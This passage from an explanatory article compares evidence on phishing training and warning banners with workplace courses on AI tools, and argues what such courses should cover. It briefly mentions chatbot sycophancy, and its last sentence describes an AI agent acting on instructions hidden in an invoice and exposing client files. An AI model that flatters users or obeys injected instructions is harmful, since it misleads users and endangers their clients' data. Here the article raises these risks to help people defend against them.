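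Software prevented even more clicks. The Swiss company showed a short warning above some of the fake emails, and those groups clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times for groups without a warning. A longer warning that listed reasons for suspicion did no better. The test somewhat overstated the warnings' effect, because the company put them only on its fake emails, and staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. Instead of more training, Ho and colleagues recommend technical defences, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. Such measures rank above training in the hierarchy of controls.

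### What carries over to AI courses

Completion figures for an AI course are poor evidence of attention. In San Diego, 84% of staff were up to date with their training, which would count as a success in most of the AI programs described so far. But being up to date had no visible connection with how staff responded to phishing emails. Measuring time on the page wouldn't solve the problem, because staff who had spent longer on the training pages were no less likely to click on a phishing link later.

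Phishing research also suggests that more lessons on a familiar risk will add little. The Swiss interviewees knew the signs of a fake email and missed them anyway. Many people already know that chatbots make things up, but many office workers have probably never heard of sycophancy or prompt injection. A course has more to gain from spending its few minutes of attention on those two risks than on another reminder about hallucination.

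An employer could use the phishing report button for chatbot errors almost unchanged. A clerk who notices the company chatbot giving an old refund deadline could report it in one click, and whoever maintains the chatbot could correct the source page before the error misleads another customer. Reporting helps less with one-off errors. Many people receive much the same phishing email, but a chatbot that invents a footnote for one consultant may never invent it again.

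The email warnings worked partly because they appeared on only some emails, whereas the standard chatbot notice appears under every answer. Software could do better by marking only the citations it can't find in a library catalogue, which would have flagged most of Deloitte's invented references. It could catch a wrong repair estimate in a summary only by comparing the summary with the inspector's report.

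### Where the comparison breaks

The phishing results probably overstate how well AI courses work in one respect. Deleting an unwanted email takes almost no time, but checking a chatbot's answer uses up some of the time people hoped to save by using it. A clerk has no reason to trust a strange email, but one who doubts an AI draft still has a letter to send by five o'clock.

In another respect, these results may be too pessimistic. The San Diego training pages interrupted people who were trying to do something else, while anyone who signs up for an AI course presumably wants to learn something. A volunteer on the Labor Department's text-message course is probably more like the laboratory volunteers who spent 15 minutes on the lesson. The San Diego results are the better guide for employees who have to finish a compulsory module by a deadline.

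Phishing also calls for a different decision, because the whole email is bad and the right response is to delete or report it. An AI draft may have 30 good sentences and one bad one, so blanket suspicion of the kind seen in Estonia does more harm with AI than with email.

A small drop in mistakes also usually helps more with AI letters than with phishing. Seventeen fewer clicks per 1,000 hardly help a company when an attacker needs only one stolen password. A wrong date in an AI letter usually harms only the person who receives it, so a course that prevented 17 wrong letters in every 1,000 would spare 17 customers. An effect as small as San Diego's could therefore justify an AI course that takes staff a few minutes. Agents are the exception, because an employee who lets one act on instructions hidden in a single invoice could expose a whole folder of client files.
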